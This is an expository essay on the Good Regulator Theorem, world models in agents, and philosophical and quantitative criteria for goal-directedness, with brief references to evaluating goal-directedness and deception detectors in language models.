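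This controller assumes that the bath loses heat at a rate of 0.1. If a worn lid raises the true rate to 0.12, the water will settle at 30.8 degrees, whereas the combined controller would still bring it back to 37. Acting on causes therefore requires an accurate description of the system, while correcting errors seems to require much less. Conant and Ashby nevertheless claimed in their title that *every* good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. If so, designers could build a model without worrying that it might waste time, and neuroscientists would know that a brain that regulates well must contain models of its surroundings.

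For the proof, they judged success by the entropy of the outcomes instead of a goal set, so the best regulators make the outcomes vary as little as possible. They proved that the simplest of these regulators has one definite response to each state of the system, given by a function h from the system's states S to the regulator's responses R.

The proof starts with a regulator that chooses at random between two responses to the same state of the system, where the two responses lead to different outcomes. The regulator could use one response more often and the other less, making the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, which always lowers the entropy. For example, two outcomes with probabilities of 0.5 each have an entropy of 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.97. So the original regulator was not the best possible. In the best regulator, all the responses to a given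 state must lead to the same outcome, so a designer can keep one of them and discard the rest without changing any outcome. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state.

Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models, but called these unnecessarily complex. This concession alone makes "every" in their title too strong.

A larger problem is that "model" in the theorem means only that the regulator's response depends in a definite way on the state of the system. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth pointed out that a regulator that passes on whatever it receives would count as a model. So would one that always responds the same way, if that response is best in every state. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that a definition this permissive covers systems that use no internal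 model, so the theorem is no evidence that good performance requires one.

Wentworth's other main complaint was that the regulator in the proof has perfect knowledge of the system. Most real regulators have to work out the state from incomplete evidence, which is why anyone would want a model. The mathematician John Baez also got stuck on the paper and ended up proving what he guessed was its core. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), the original paper has over 1,700 citations, yet people still debate whether it proves the claim in its title.

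Judging a regulator by the entropy of its outcomes matters most for design, because that measure leaves out the goal. For example, a bath with a broken heater has no variety in its temperature if the room stays at 10 degrees. One commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* gave a similar example of a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to clean them will sometimes fail, so the outcomes vary. One that does nothing keeps the streets reliably full of garbage, which gives lower entropy. Another commenter replied that "good" here means good at making things regular, which is what Conant and Ashby said they meant. Wentworth added that a designer can choose which quantity's entropy to minimise, and can construct one whose entropy falls as the results improve. That works, but the designer must first know which results are better.

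Wentworth's repair describes conditions in which a regulator has to store something like a model. Suppose a caretaker reads a barometer in the morning and leaves a note for whoever runs the heating that evening. Depending on the reading, the chance of frost is 10, 50 or 90 per cent. If the rule is always to turn on the heating when the chance is above 30 per cent, the caretaker need only write "yes" or "no". But if the owner might announce any threshold in the evening, the note has to distinguish all three chances, because "yes" would cover both 50 and 90 per cent, and a threshold of 70 requires different actions for each.

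In general, the regulator receives some evidence, stores part of it, and is later given one of many possible tasks. If two pieces of evidence give the same probabilities for the state of the system, the best actions are the same, so a regulator that uses as little memory as possible will store the same thing for both. If they give different probabilities, and the possible tasks are varied enough, at least one task will require different actions, so the stored information must differ. The stored information therefore corresponds exactly to the probabilities of the system's states, given the evidence.

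This proof requires the regulator to decide optimally, to receive its information in stages, to store as little as possible and to face a wide enough range of tasks. Few real regulators meet all these conditions exactly. The result also concerns which information the regulator keeps, not whether its parts are arranged like those of the system. Wentworth said he found the question of arrangement more promising.

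Later work on AI agents weakens some of these requirements. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can pursue many goals, each with several steps. It proves that anyone who can see how such an agent acts on each goal can work out approximately how its environment behaves. A researcher gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For instance, the agent might have to commit to an action succeeding either at most 6 times in 10 attempts or more than 6 times. A competent agent will usually choose the more likely outcome. By varying this threshold and noting where the agent's choice switches, the researcher can estimate the probability that the action succeeds.

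Their formula relates the accuracy of the estimate to the agent's ability. For example, if an agent does at least 90 per cent as well as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate of a probability whose true value is 0.5 will be within 0.075 of that value. But Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can produce immediate results perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities.

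*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, although the estimates are less accurate. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that agents perform well on average across the goals, and shows that agents which can't observe everything need a memory that preserves the relevant predictions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines what agents must remember when they have to infer their circumstances from experience. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction that none of its goals test, so the set of goals determines how much of a model the agent needs.

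*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) keeps the broad claim but changes what "model" means. It compares a system's output with and without the regulator. If the regulator makes the shortest possible description of the output many bits shorter, the regulator and the system probably share about that many bits of information. Each bit of shortfall makes the explanation about half as probable. As with entropy, however, a simple output need not be desirable.

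Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates consistently as it receives information. The combined controller is a rough example. Once the water temperature has settled, the controller's running total is 10.8 if the surroundings are at 10 degrees and 14.8 if they are at 0, so an observer could treat a total of 14.8 as the belief that it is freezing outside. But the total would also be 14.8 if the surroundings were at 12 degrees and a missing lid had raised the heat loss by about half. The controller heats the water correctly in both cases, and nothing in it determines which belief it has.

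Some of these interpretations are trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which holds a door open just by being there. Their theorem allows an observer to attribute an unchanging belief to the doorstop, but they see little reason to take that belief seriously. They also reject the advice Conant and Ashby drew from their own theorem, that a designer should begin by building a model. For a bath with one fixed goal, a running total is enough. A model is more useful when the regulator has to handle a wider range of goals or act before an error appears.

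### What a stated goal leaves out

A regulator can meet a stated goal perfectly and still disappoint its designer. The weak controller won when the goal was to use the least heat while staying above 33 degrees. If the bath contains enzymes that work properly only at 37, that goal was wrong, and comparing the controllers did not reveal this. The strong controller is close to ideal if the only goal is to keep the water within half a degree of its setting. But if someone fills the bath with water at 10 degrees, it will call for 267 degrees of heating a minute, which no ordinary laboratory heater could supply. The comparison began with a warm bath, so nobody had mentioned the heater's power.

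Adding such requirements to the goal helps only with problems someone has thought of. A designer can look for others by testing the regulator against disturbances outside the original list and checking whether the results are acceptable, even when they fall inside the goal set.

Even a complete goal might not determine which mechanism to build. Ashby treated design as selection from a range of possible machines, and measured it in bits, the same unit used for communication. Choosing one of the four bath controllers takes 2 bits. A goal of 36.5 to 37.5 degrees, ignoring the first ten minutes, rules out the weak and integral controllers, which supplies 1 bit. The other bit has to come from examining the equipment. If the thermometer is at the end of a pipe that delays its reading by 30 seconds, the strong controller will make the water temperature swing more and more widely, and the engineer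 should choose the combined one.

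## Which physical systems count as goal-directed

Few people would say that a marble in a bowl is trying to reach the bottom, but if goal-seeking is a form of stability, the marble seeks a goal. When released near the rim, it rolls down, overshoots, rolls back and eventually stops at the bottom, and it does the same after a push. "The bottom of the bowl" is even a good intermediate variable, because it lets us predict where the marble will end up without using any mechanics.

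One way to try to exclude the marble is to require a further feature that marbles lack. Another is to judge a system by how well a description in terms of goals fits or predicts its behaviour. We can compare these approaches on four cases: the marble; a thermostat; Ashby's homeostat, which changes its connections until its magnets settle; and the kitten that has not yet learned how close to sit to the fire.

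### Responses that match the circumstances

The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff proposed a test for goal-directedness in *Analytical Biology* (1950). Suppose a mouse runs behind a sofa and can come out at either end, and a cat waits at one end and catches it. One catch could be luck, so we have to ask what would have happened if the mouse had set off the other way. The mouse would have come out at the other end, and the cat, having seen which way it went, would have been waiting there.

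R is the cat's response, E is the circumstance it has to match, and G is the later outcome. R and E are *directively correlated* towards G if some earlier event C affects both of them, and if only matching pairs of R and E lead to G. C comes first and G last, so the definition doesn't require future causes. But as Tugby notes, it is counterfactual, because it depends on what would have happened if C had been different.

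A thermostat meets this definition. The weather affects both how much heat a room loses and how long the heater runs, and the room stays near 20 degrees only if the heat supplied matches the heat lost. The homeostat also meets it, because in Ashby's test with two units, the magnets could settle only when the switch had matched the direction he had reversed. The kitten's first reactions do not match the fire, since it may dab at the coals however hot they are, but over several months its learning does match it. If the glowing object in the hearth had been a harmless lamp, the kitten would have learned to sleep against it.

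The marble nearly qualifies as goal-directed, because a push determines both how far it moves and how strongly gravity pulls it back. Sommerhoff excluded such cases by requiring R and E to be independent, so that either could in principle have had a different value at that moment. The marble fails this requirement because its position on the slope fixes the pull.

A lake with a wide outlet is harder to exclude. When heavy rain increases the flow into the lake, the level rises slightly and more water flows out. At any moment the outflow depends on the level and not on the inflow, so inflow and outflow are independent, and the level stays steady only if they match. The lake therefore meets Sommerhoff's definition, although, like the marble, it has no goal.

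### Nagel's conditions

Ernest Nagel developed a similar idea for systems with several interacting parts. For example, mammals' blood is about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water from it and the muscles release water into it. If an animal drinks a lot and nothing else changes, its blood will become too dilute. Nagel called this kind of change a *primary variation*, one that would take the system out of its goal state if the other parts stayed the same. A system is *directively organized* if, for some range of primary variations, the other parts change in ways that keep it in the goal state or bring it back.

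Such a system shows *plasticity*, meaning it can reach the same state from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistence*, meaning it adjusts to things that would otherwise stop it. The marble shows both, and Nagel admitted that the concept of goal-directedness would be superfluous if it covered nearly every process that restores an equilibrium. He therefore also required the variables to be independent. If someone disconnects a Watt governor from its engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the weights, whereas the marble's position determines the force on it.

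In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tries to turn this condition into a workable test, but almost every version wrongly counts some pendulum as goal-directed. If the test requires two independent variables to govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because its length changes with the temperature. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet passes. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the pendulum above the magnet, but also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood and not to each other.

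Nagel later suggested that the balance must come from the way the system is put together and not only from laws of nature, which is why dismantling the governor destroys the balance. Bedau replies that smashing the bowl also destroys the marble's balance. Requiring a goal-directed system to have complicated causes does not help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum that hangs from a balloon above an electromagnet, with a distant waterfall powering the magnet and the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge controlling the pendulum's length. Its motion has very complicated causes, but it is no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum.

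Rosenblueth and colleagues had a simpler way to exclude the marble. It rolls back using energy from the push, so in their scheme its behaviour is passive. The same rule excludes the lake, whose energy arrives with the water. But it doesn't exclude the Sun, which supplies its own energy and regulates its own output. If fusion in the core speeds up, the core expands and cools, and fusion slows down again.

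Tugby reports that other philosophers accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only to a low degree, because it copes with a narrow range of disturbances. This view avoids a strict cutoff between systems that are goal-directed and systems that aren't, but it leaves them hard to compare. A thermostat copes with 15 degrees of variation in outdoor temperature and a marble with 5 centimetres of displacement, and the two have no common scale. The view also implies that a bigger bowl would make the marble more goal-directed.

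Bedau also objects that all such tests assign the wrong goal to faulty systems. If a damaged thermostat holds a room at 26 degrees with its dial at 20, its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to 26, so the tests identify 26 as its goal. That is a problem only if a system has a single thing called its goal. The state reached is 26 degrees and the owner's standard is still 20, and we need both figures to say that the thermostat is faulty.

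### Whether the end has to be good for something

According to Bedau, the marble lacks a goal because nothing benefits from its reaching the bottom. If an animal had an organ like a marble in a bowl that helped it keep its balance, or if people used a marble in a bowl to check whether a shelf was steady, the marble would roll exactly as before but would be part of a goal-directed system. Greater complexity alone doesn't explain the difference, since a solar system with many planets and moons is complex and has no goal.

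In Bedau's sense, something is good for a thing if it promotes that thing's interests, whatever anybody else wants, and only a thing that can be better or worse off has interests. Water is good for a plant but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, although the whirlpool also needs water to continue. By this test, the kitten has interests of its own from birth, while the thermostat serves its owner's interests and the homeostat serves only Ashby's. A magnet has no interests either, because it is no worse off stuck at the end of its swing than at the centre.

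Harmful behaviour is the hardest case for this view. A dog may climb over furniture and open a cupboard to get at chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs. It changes its route when someone blocks the way, and it is hard to deny that the dog is after the chocolate. Bedau could reply that an appetite for rich food is usually good for dogs. The benefit would then come on other occasions or to other dogs, as in Wright's analysis, where past results explain present behaviour.

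Bedau's argument also does not change how behaviour is explained. An experimenter who pushed the loose marble and the marble in the balance organ would record the same movements. If value distinguishes the two marbles, it does not affect how they roll, so someone asking Ashby's question can ignore it.

### Goals that belong to self-maintaining systems

Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for the benefit inside the system. Like Jonas, they start from the fact that living things must keep rebuilding themselves, and add that each part depends on the others. The liver and lungs need the heart to pump at a suitable rate, and the heart needs them. A heart that pumps too slowly therefore fails by a standard that the body itself sets.

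They reject the idea that a goal is simply the state a system tends towards, which mathematicians call an *attractor*. If it were, wherever a system ended up would be its goal, so no system could fail to reach its goal, and the main goal of every animal would be to die.

Barandiaran and Rama extend self-maintenance from the body to behaviour. An animal's habits support one another and get stronger with use, and its particular goals help keep this network of habits going. Barandiaran and Rama call behaviour teleological only if it starts in relation to a goal, adjusts to obstacles, and ends in a way that affects what the animal does next. Finding a 50-euro note in the street does not count, because the person was not walking there in order to find it. An animal moves on to something else after a success and tries another way or turns to another goal after a failure, whereas a faulty washing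 machine repeats one programme endlessly.

Barandiaran and Rama argue that goals are not attractors, using a mistake that infants make at 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A. If goals were attractors, A would now be the infant's goal, and reaching for it would not be a mistake. They explain the mistake as a conflict between a habit of reaching and the infant's memory of where the toy went. Infants look at the people around them more after a wrong search, which suggests that the infants expected to find the toy.

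The homeostat meets the behavioural requirements surprisingly well. It tries something different after each failure and stops when it succeeds, whereas a thermostat on a very cold night just leaves the heater on. But the position of the magnets does not help keep the machine in existence. For Barandiaran and Rama, an artefact has only the goals that its designer or user assigns to it. The kitten has goals of its own. It draws back from the heat, tries another distance, and goes to sleep once it is warm.

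A hunger strike is a difficult case for the theory because it is plainly purposeful but damages the body. One could answer that the striker is maintaining an identity as a campaigner. But if protecting any valued habit counts as self-maintenance, it is hard to think of a human action that would not count. The theory is also vague about how many habits make a subject. Barandiaran and Rama say only that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, so a robot whose learned habits supported one another would be hard to classify.

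### Goals as useful descriptions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict it. We can take the *physical stance* and predict the system from its construction and the laws of physics, or take the *intentional stance* and predict it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare mechanical and goal-based descriptions of several systems. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, and "the stone wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating when it is too cold" is about as short as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the current position. A full description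 of how it works would be an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal of what it does.

On this view, whether the marble has a goal depends on what we want to predict. Knowing its goal lets us predict where it will stop but not how it will get there. Likewise, knowing that the homeostat's goal is to keep its magnets centred doesn't let us predict which of its 390,625 settings it will stop at. Neither stance lets us predict how the kitten will behave at its first fire.

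*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of that stance. An observer who knows how a system would act after any series of inputs imagines surroundings for it and an event that counts as success. This reading is permissible if no other way of acting would give a better chance of succeeding at least once. McGregor and colleagues proved that every system has at least one permissible reading, though it can be trivial, with success equally likely whatever the system does.

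A stricter requirement is that the system's behaviour should be the single best way to succeed. McGregor and colleagues proved that a system can meet this requirement if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic system, the observer can imagine surroundings in which any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. A system that acts at random cannot meet the requirement, because each of the fixed behaviours it mixes would do just as well. We could therefore describe the marble as believing that it must roll exactly as it does or fail. They doubt that such interpretations would be useful, and they accept that their theory does not yet identify which interpretations are better.

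Behaviour does not reveal beliefs and goals separately either. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once, and there is a 90 per cent chance that its first move has already worked, but it cannot tell whether it did. The system should choose its second move to suit the 10 per cent of cases in which the first failed, because the second move matters only in those. An observer who did not know that one success was enough might conclude that the system had misjudged the odds.

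### Where the observer draws the boundary

A self-driving car can start from anywhere in a city and end up in the same car park. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, treats this narrowing from many starting states to a few final ones, which lowers the system's entropy, as the mark of a goal. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so the information about where the car started must have gone somewhere else. Whether entropy falls therefore depends on what the observer includes in the system.

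Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's thought experiment. A gas fills two chambers with a small door between them, and a demon opens the door only for molecules moving from right to left. If there are 100 molecules, each equally likely to start on either side, recording which side each one is on takes 100 bits. When they are all on the left it takes none, so the gas appears to have the goal of shrinking. But the demon's memory now contains the 100 bits. If the observer counts the demon as part of the system, the entropy has not changed and the system no longer appears to have a goal.

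The heated room works the same way. Many different winters produce nearly the same indoor temperature, and information about how cold each one was ends up in the gas bill. Information about the marble's starting height ends up in the small amount of heat left in the bowl and the air. All four systems therefore have goals if we draw their boundaries in the right place, although the kitten's behaviour narrows only as it learns.

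Samengo accepts that even a trivial local fall in entropy is enough for a system to count as goal-directed, so anyone who wants to exclude the marble will need another criterion. In practice, she argues, observers ascribe a goal only when it makes prediction easier. If the demon worked only some of the time, saying that the gas "wants to shrink" would predict its behaviour badly. Goals are still not a matter of taste, because once someone has stated the boundary, whether entropy falls inside it is a question of fact.

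### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They consider two kinds of hypothesis about a moving object. A *device* responds in a fixed way to its immediate situation, apart from occasional errors. An *agent* has a goal and usually takes a shortest route to it. If both are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

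One test used a triangle moving round a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses predicted each move from the square in front of the triangle and its last move. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle's goal was one of the balloons. When it went round in circles for 25 steps, the odds were over 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. In another run, it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. It still counted as an agent, because a simple device would have been unlikely to get there at all.

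The result depends heavily on which hypotheses the observer allows. In one run the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. An observer who allowed that agents could change their goals would conclude that it was almost certainly an agent, while one who didn't would conclude that it was almost certainly a device. A marble would count as a device, because "accelerate downhill" predicts its whole path. An observer who recorded every move of the homeostat's switches, which follow a table of random numbers, would class the homeostat as a device, but one who recorded only where the magnets finished might well class it as an agent.

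### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. In their example, a mouse can go left or right and there is cheese on one side. They calculate how a mouse pursuing the cheese would behave at every level of competence, making as few other assumptions as possible, and choose the level that fits best. If the mouse goes the right way with probability p, its score works out as

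ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The same formula can describe how a kitten learns. Suppose the kitten is too hot as often as it is too cold, and each time it moves either towards the fire or away from it.

| Chance of moving the right way | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 1.00 | 0.69 |

A thermostat that always switches the right way also scores 0.69, as does a marble, because it always rolls towards the bottom. The measure shows how strongly a goal predicts behaviour, but not whether simple mechanics would predict it equally well. A thermostat with its wires reversed scores 0.69 too, because it always makes the temperature worse. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could give such systems a negative score.

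A system's score also depends on which variable we measure. The homeostat does very well if we measure whether its switches move when the magnets are out of range and stay put otherwise, but no better than chance if we measure which setting it tries next. At the extreme, every deterministic system gets the highest possible score if we define its goal as doing exactly what it does.

A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. The kitten may want to be warm from the start but not know how to get warm. Tests of language models have the same problem, so *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has. It compares what models achieve on larger tasks with what their separate abilities should allow, and finds that most of the models available at the time, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI,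 were not fully goal-directed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent coped with changes to its surroundings that did not add difficulty, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The study also examined the agent's internal activity for information about its goal, which could help where behaviour alone is ambiguous.

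### Where the criteria disagree

| Criterion | Marble | Thermostat | Homeostat | Kitten, for warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive correlation | No | Yes | Yes, after its search | Only as it learns |
| Nagel's conditions | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Only as it learns |
| Good for something | Only as an organ or instrument | Yes, for its owner | Only for its user | Yes |
| Self-maintenance | No | Assigned goal only | Assigned goal only | Yes |
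| Intentional stance | For where it stops | Borderline | For the result only | Not at first |
| Falling entropy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as it learns |
| Agent or device | Device | Borderline | Depends on the record | Unclear at first |
| Predictive score | 0.69 | 0.69 | From 0 to 0.69 | Rises from 0 |

The criteria conflict over the kitten as much as over the marble. Warmth matters to the kitten before it can do anything effective to get warm, so it meets the tests that require a beneficiary from the start, but it meets most of the behavioural tests only once it has learned. The homeostat meets behavioural tests but not those that require a beneficiary, because it searches effectively for a state that does it no good. The question "Is it goal-directed?" therefore combines two questions, whether an outcome matters to a system and whether the system's behaviour tends to produce that outcome.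 Ashby's account of learning explains how an animal to which warmth matters comes to behave in ways that produce it.

### When several goals fit equally well

Richard Taylor thought that we call the room's temperature a thermostat's goal, rather than the curvature of its metal strip, only because of our own interests. If a lamp heats the strip but not the whole room, the thermostat responds to the strip's curvature, so the curvature fits its behaviour better as a goal. But if someone then holds the strip against the contact with a finger, the heater runs whatever the curvature would otherwise have been. Each test leads to a goal closer to the mechanism, until the best-fitting one is "turn on the heater whenever the circuit is complete", which fits perfectly but only describes how the device works.

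MacDermott and colleagues found a milder version of this in a simulation where an agent had to reach a goal area on a grid. As they enlarged the area, reaching it became weaker evidence of a goal, because more kinds of behaviour would succeed. But the agent always went to the nearest squares of the area, so a narrower goal of reaching just those squares fitted its behaviour better than the goal it was designed to achieve. They also proved that if a system can affect a distant result only through a nearer one, it will seem at least as directed towards the nearer one. For example, a cat that opens a cupboard that always contains food will score at least as high for opening the door as for getting the food.

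The description that fits a system's behaviour most closely is therefore not always the most useful one. Saying that a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees helps to predict how warm the room will be in January, but not what will happen if someone puts a lamp under the thermostat.

Often nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish between two possible goals. While the coin was always at the right-hand end, the CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted "get the coin" and "go right" equally well. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive limits on how well past behaviour alone can predict what an agent will do in new surroundings, even if we assume that a model of the world guides the agent. There is also no complete list of goals to test. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a tennis player, who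 may be trying to win, to win by a certain margin or to win within a certain time. Powers's test has the same limitation.

A system's behaviour may fit several goals. If some disturbance would make those goals require different behaviour, the system's present construction already determines which one it would follow. Before anyone moved the coin, the CoinRun agent was already disposed to run past it if it was moved. If no disturbance could separate the goals, there is no further fact about which one the system has. For a marble in an ordinary bowl, "reach the lowest point" and "reach the least potential energy" are the same goal, and the choice between them is only a matter of convenience.

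Tugby finds this kind of answer unsatisfactory for animals and people. His baby son sometimes cried at night while his parents slept through it. The baby might have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and Tugby thinks there should be a definite fact about which. There may well be such a fact. If only milk would have stopped the crying, that was because of something in the baby's state, even though nobody got up to feed him. But if milk or a cuddle would have worked equally well, and nothing in his state favoured either, he was not crying for one of them in particular.

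Some cyberneticians answer that an inner representation determines a system's goal, as the position of a thermostat's dial might. Tugby objects that representing something seems to require a mind, which a thermostat lacks. The dial can still determine what temperature the thermostat will hold without representing it in that sense. But it cannot determine whether the goal is a warm room or a bent strip, because its setting is the same for both.

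*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that there may be no fact about which of several sets of beliefs and goals a system has if they all predict the same behaviour in the situations we care about. Observers can usually start from a short list of likely motives for an animal, such as feeding and fleeing, but they have no such list for a language model. One obvious candidate is the goal of reducing the training loss, the measure of error that training brings down, but this is too abstract to predict much about what a model will do next.
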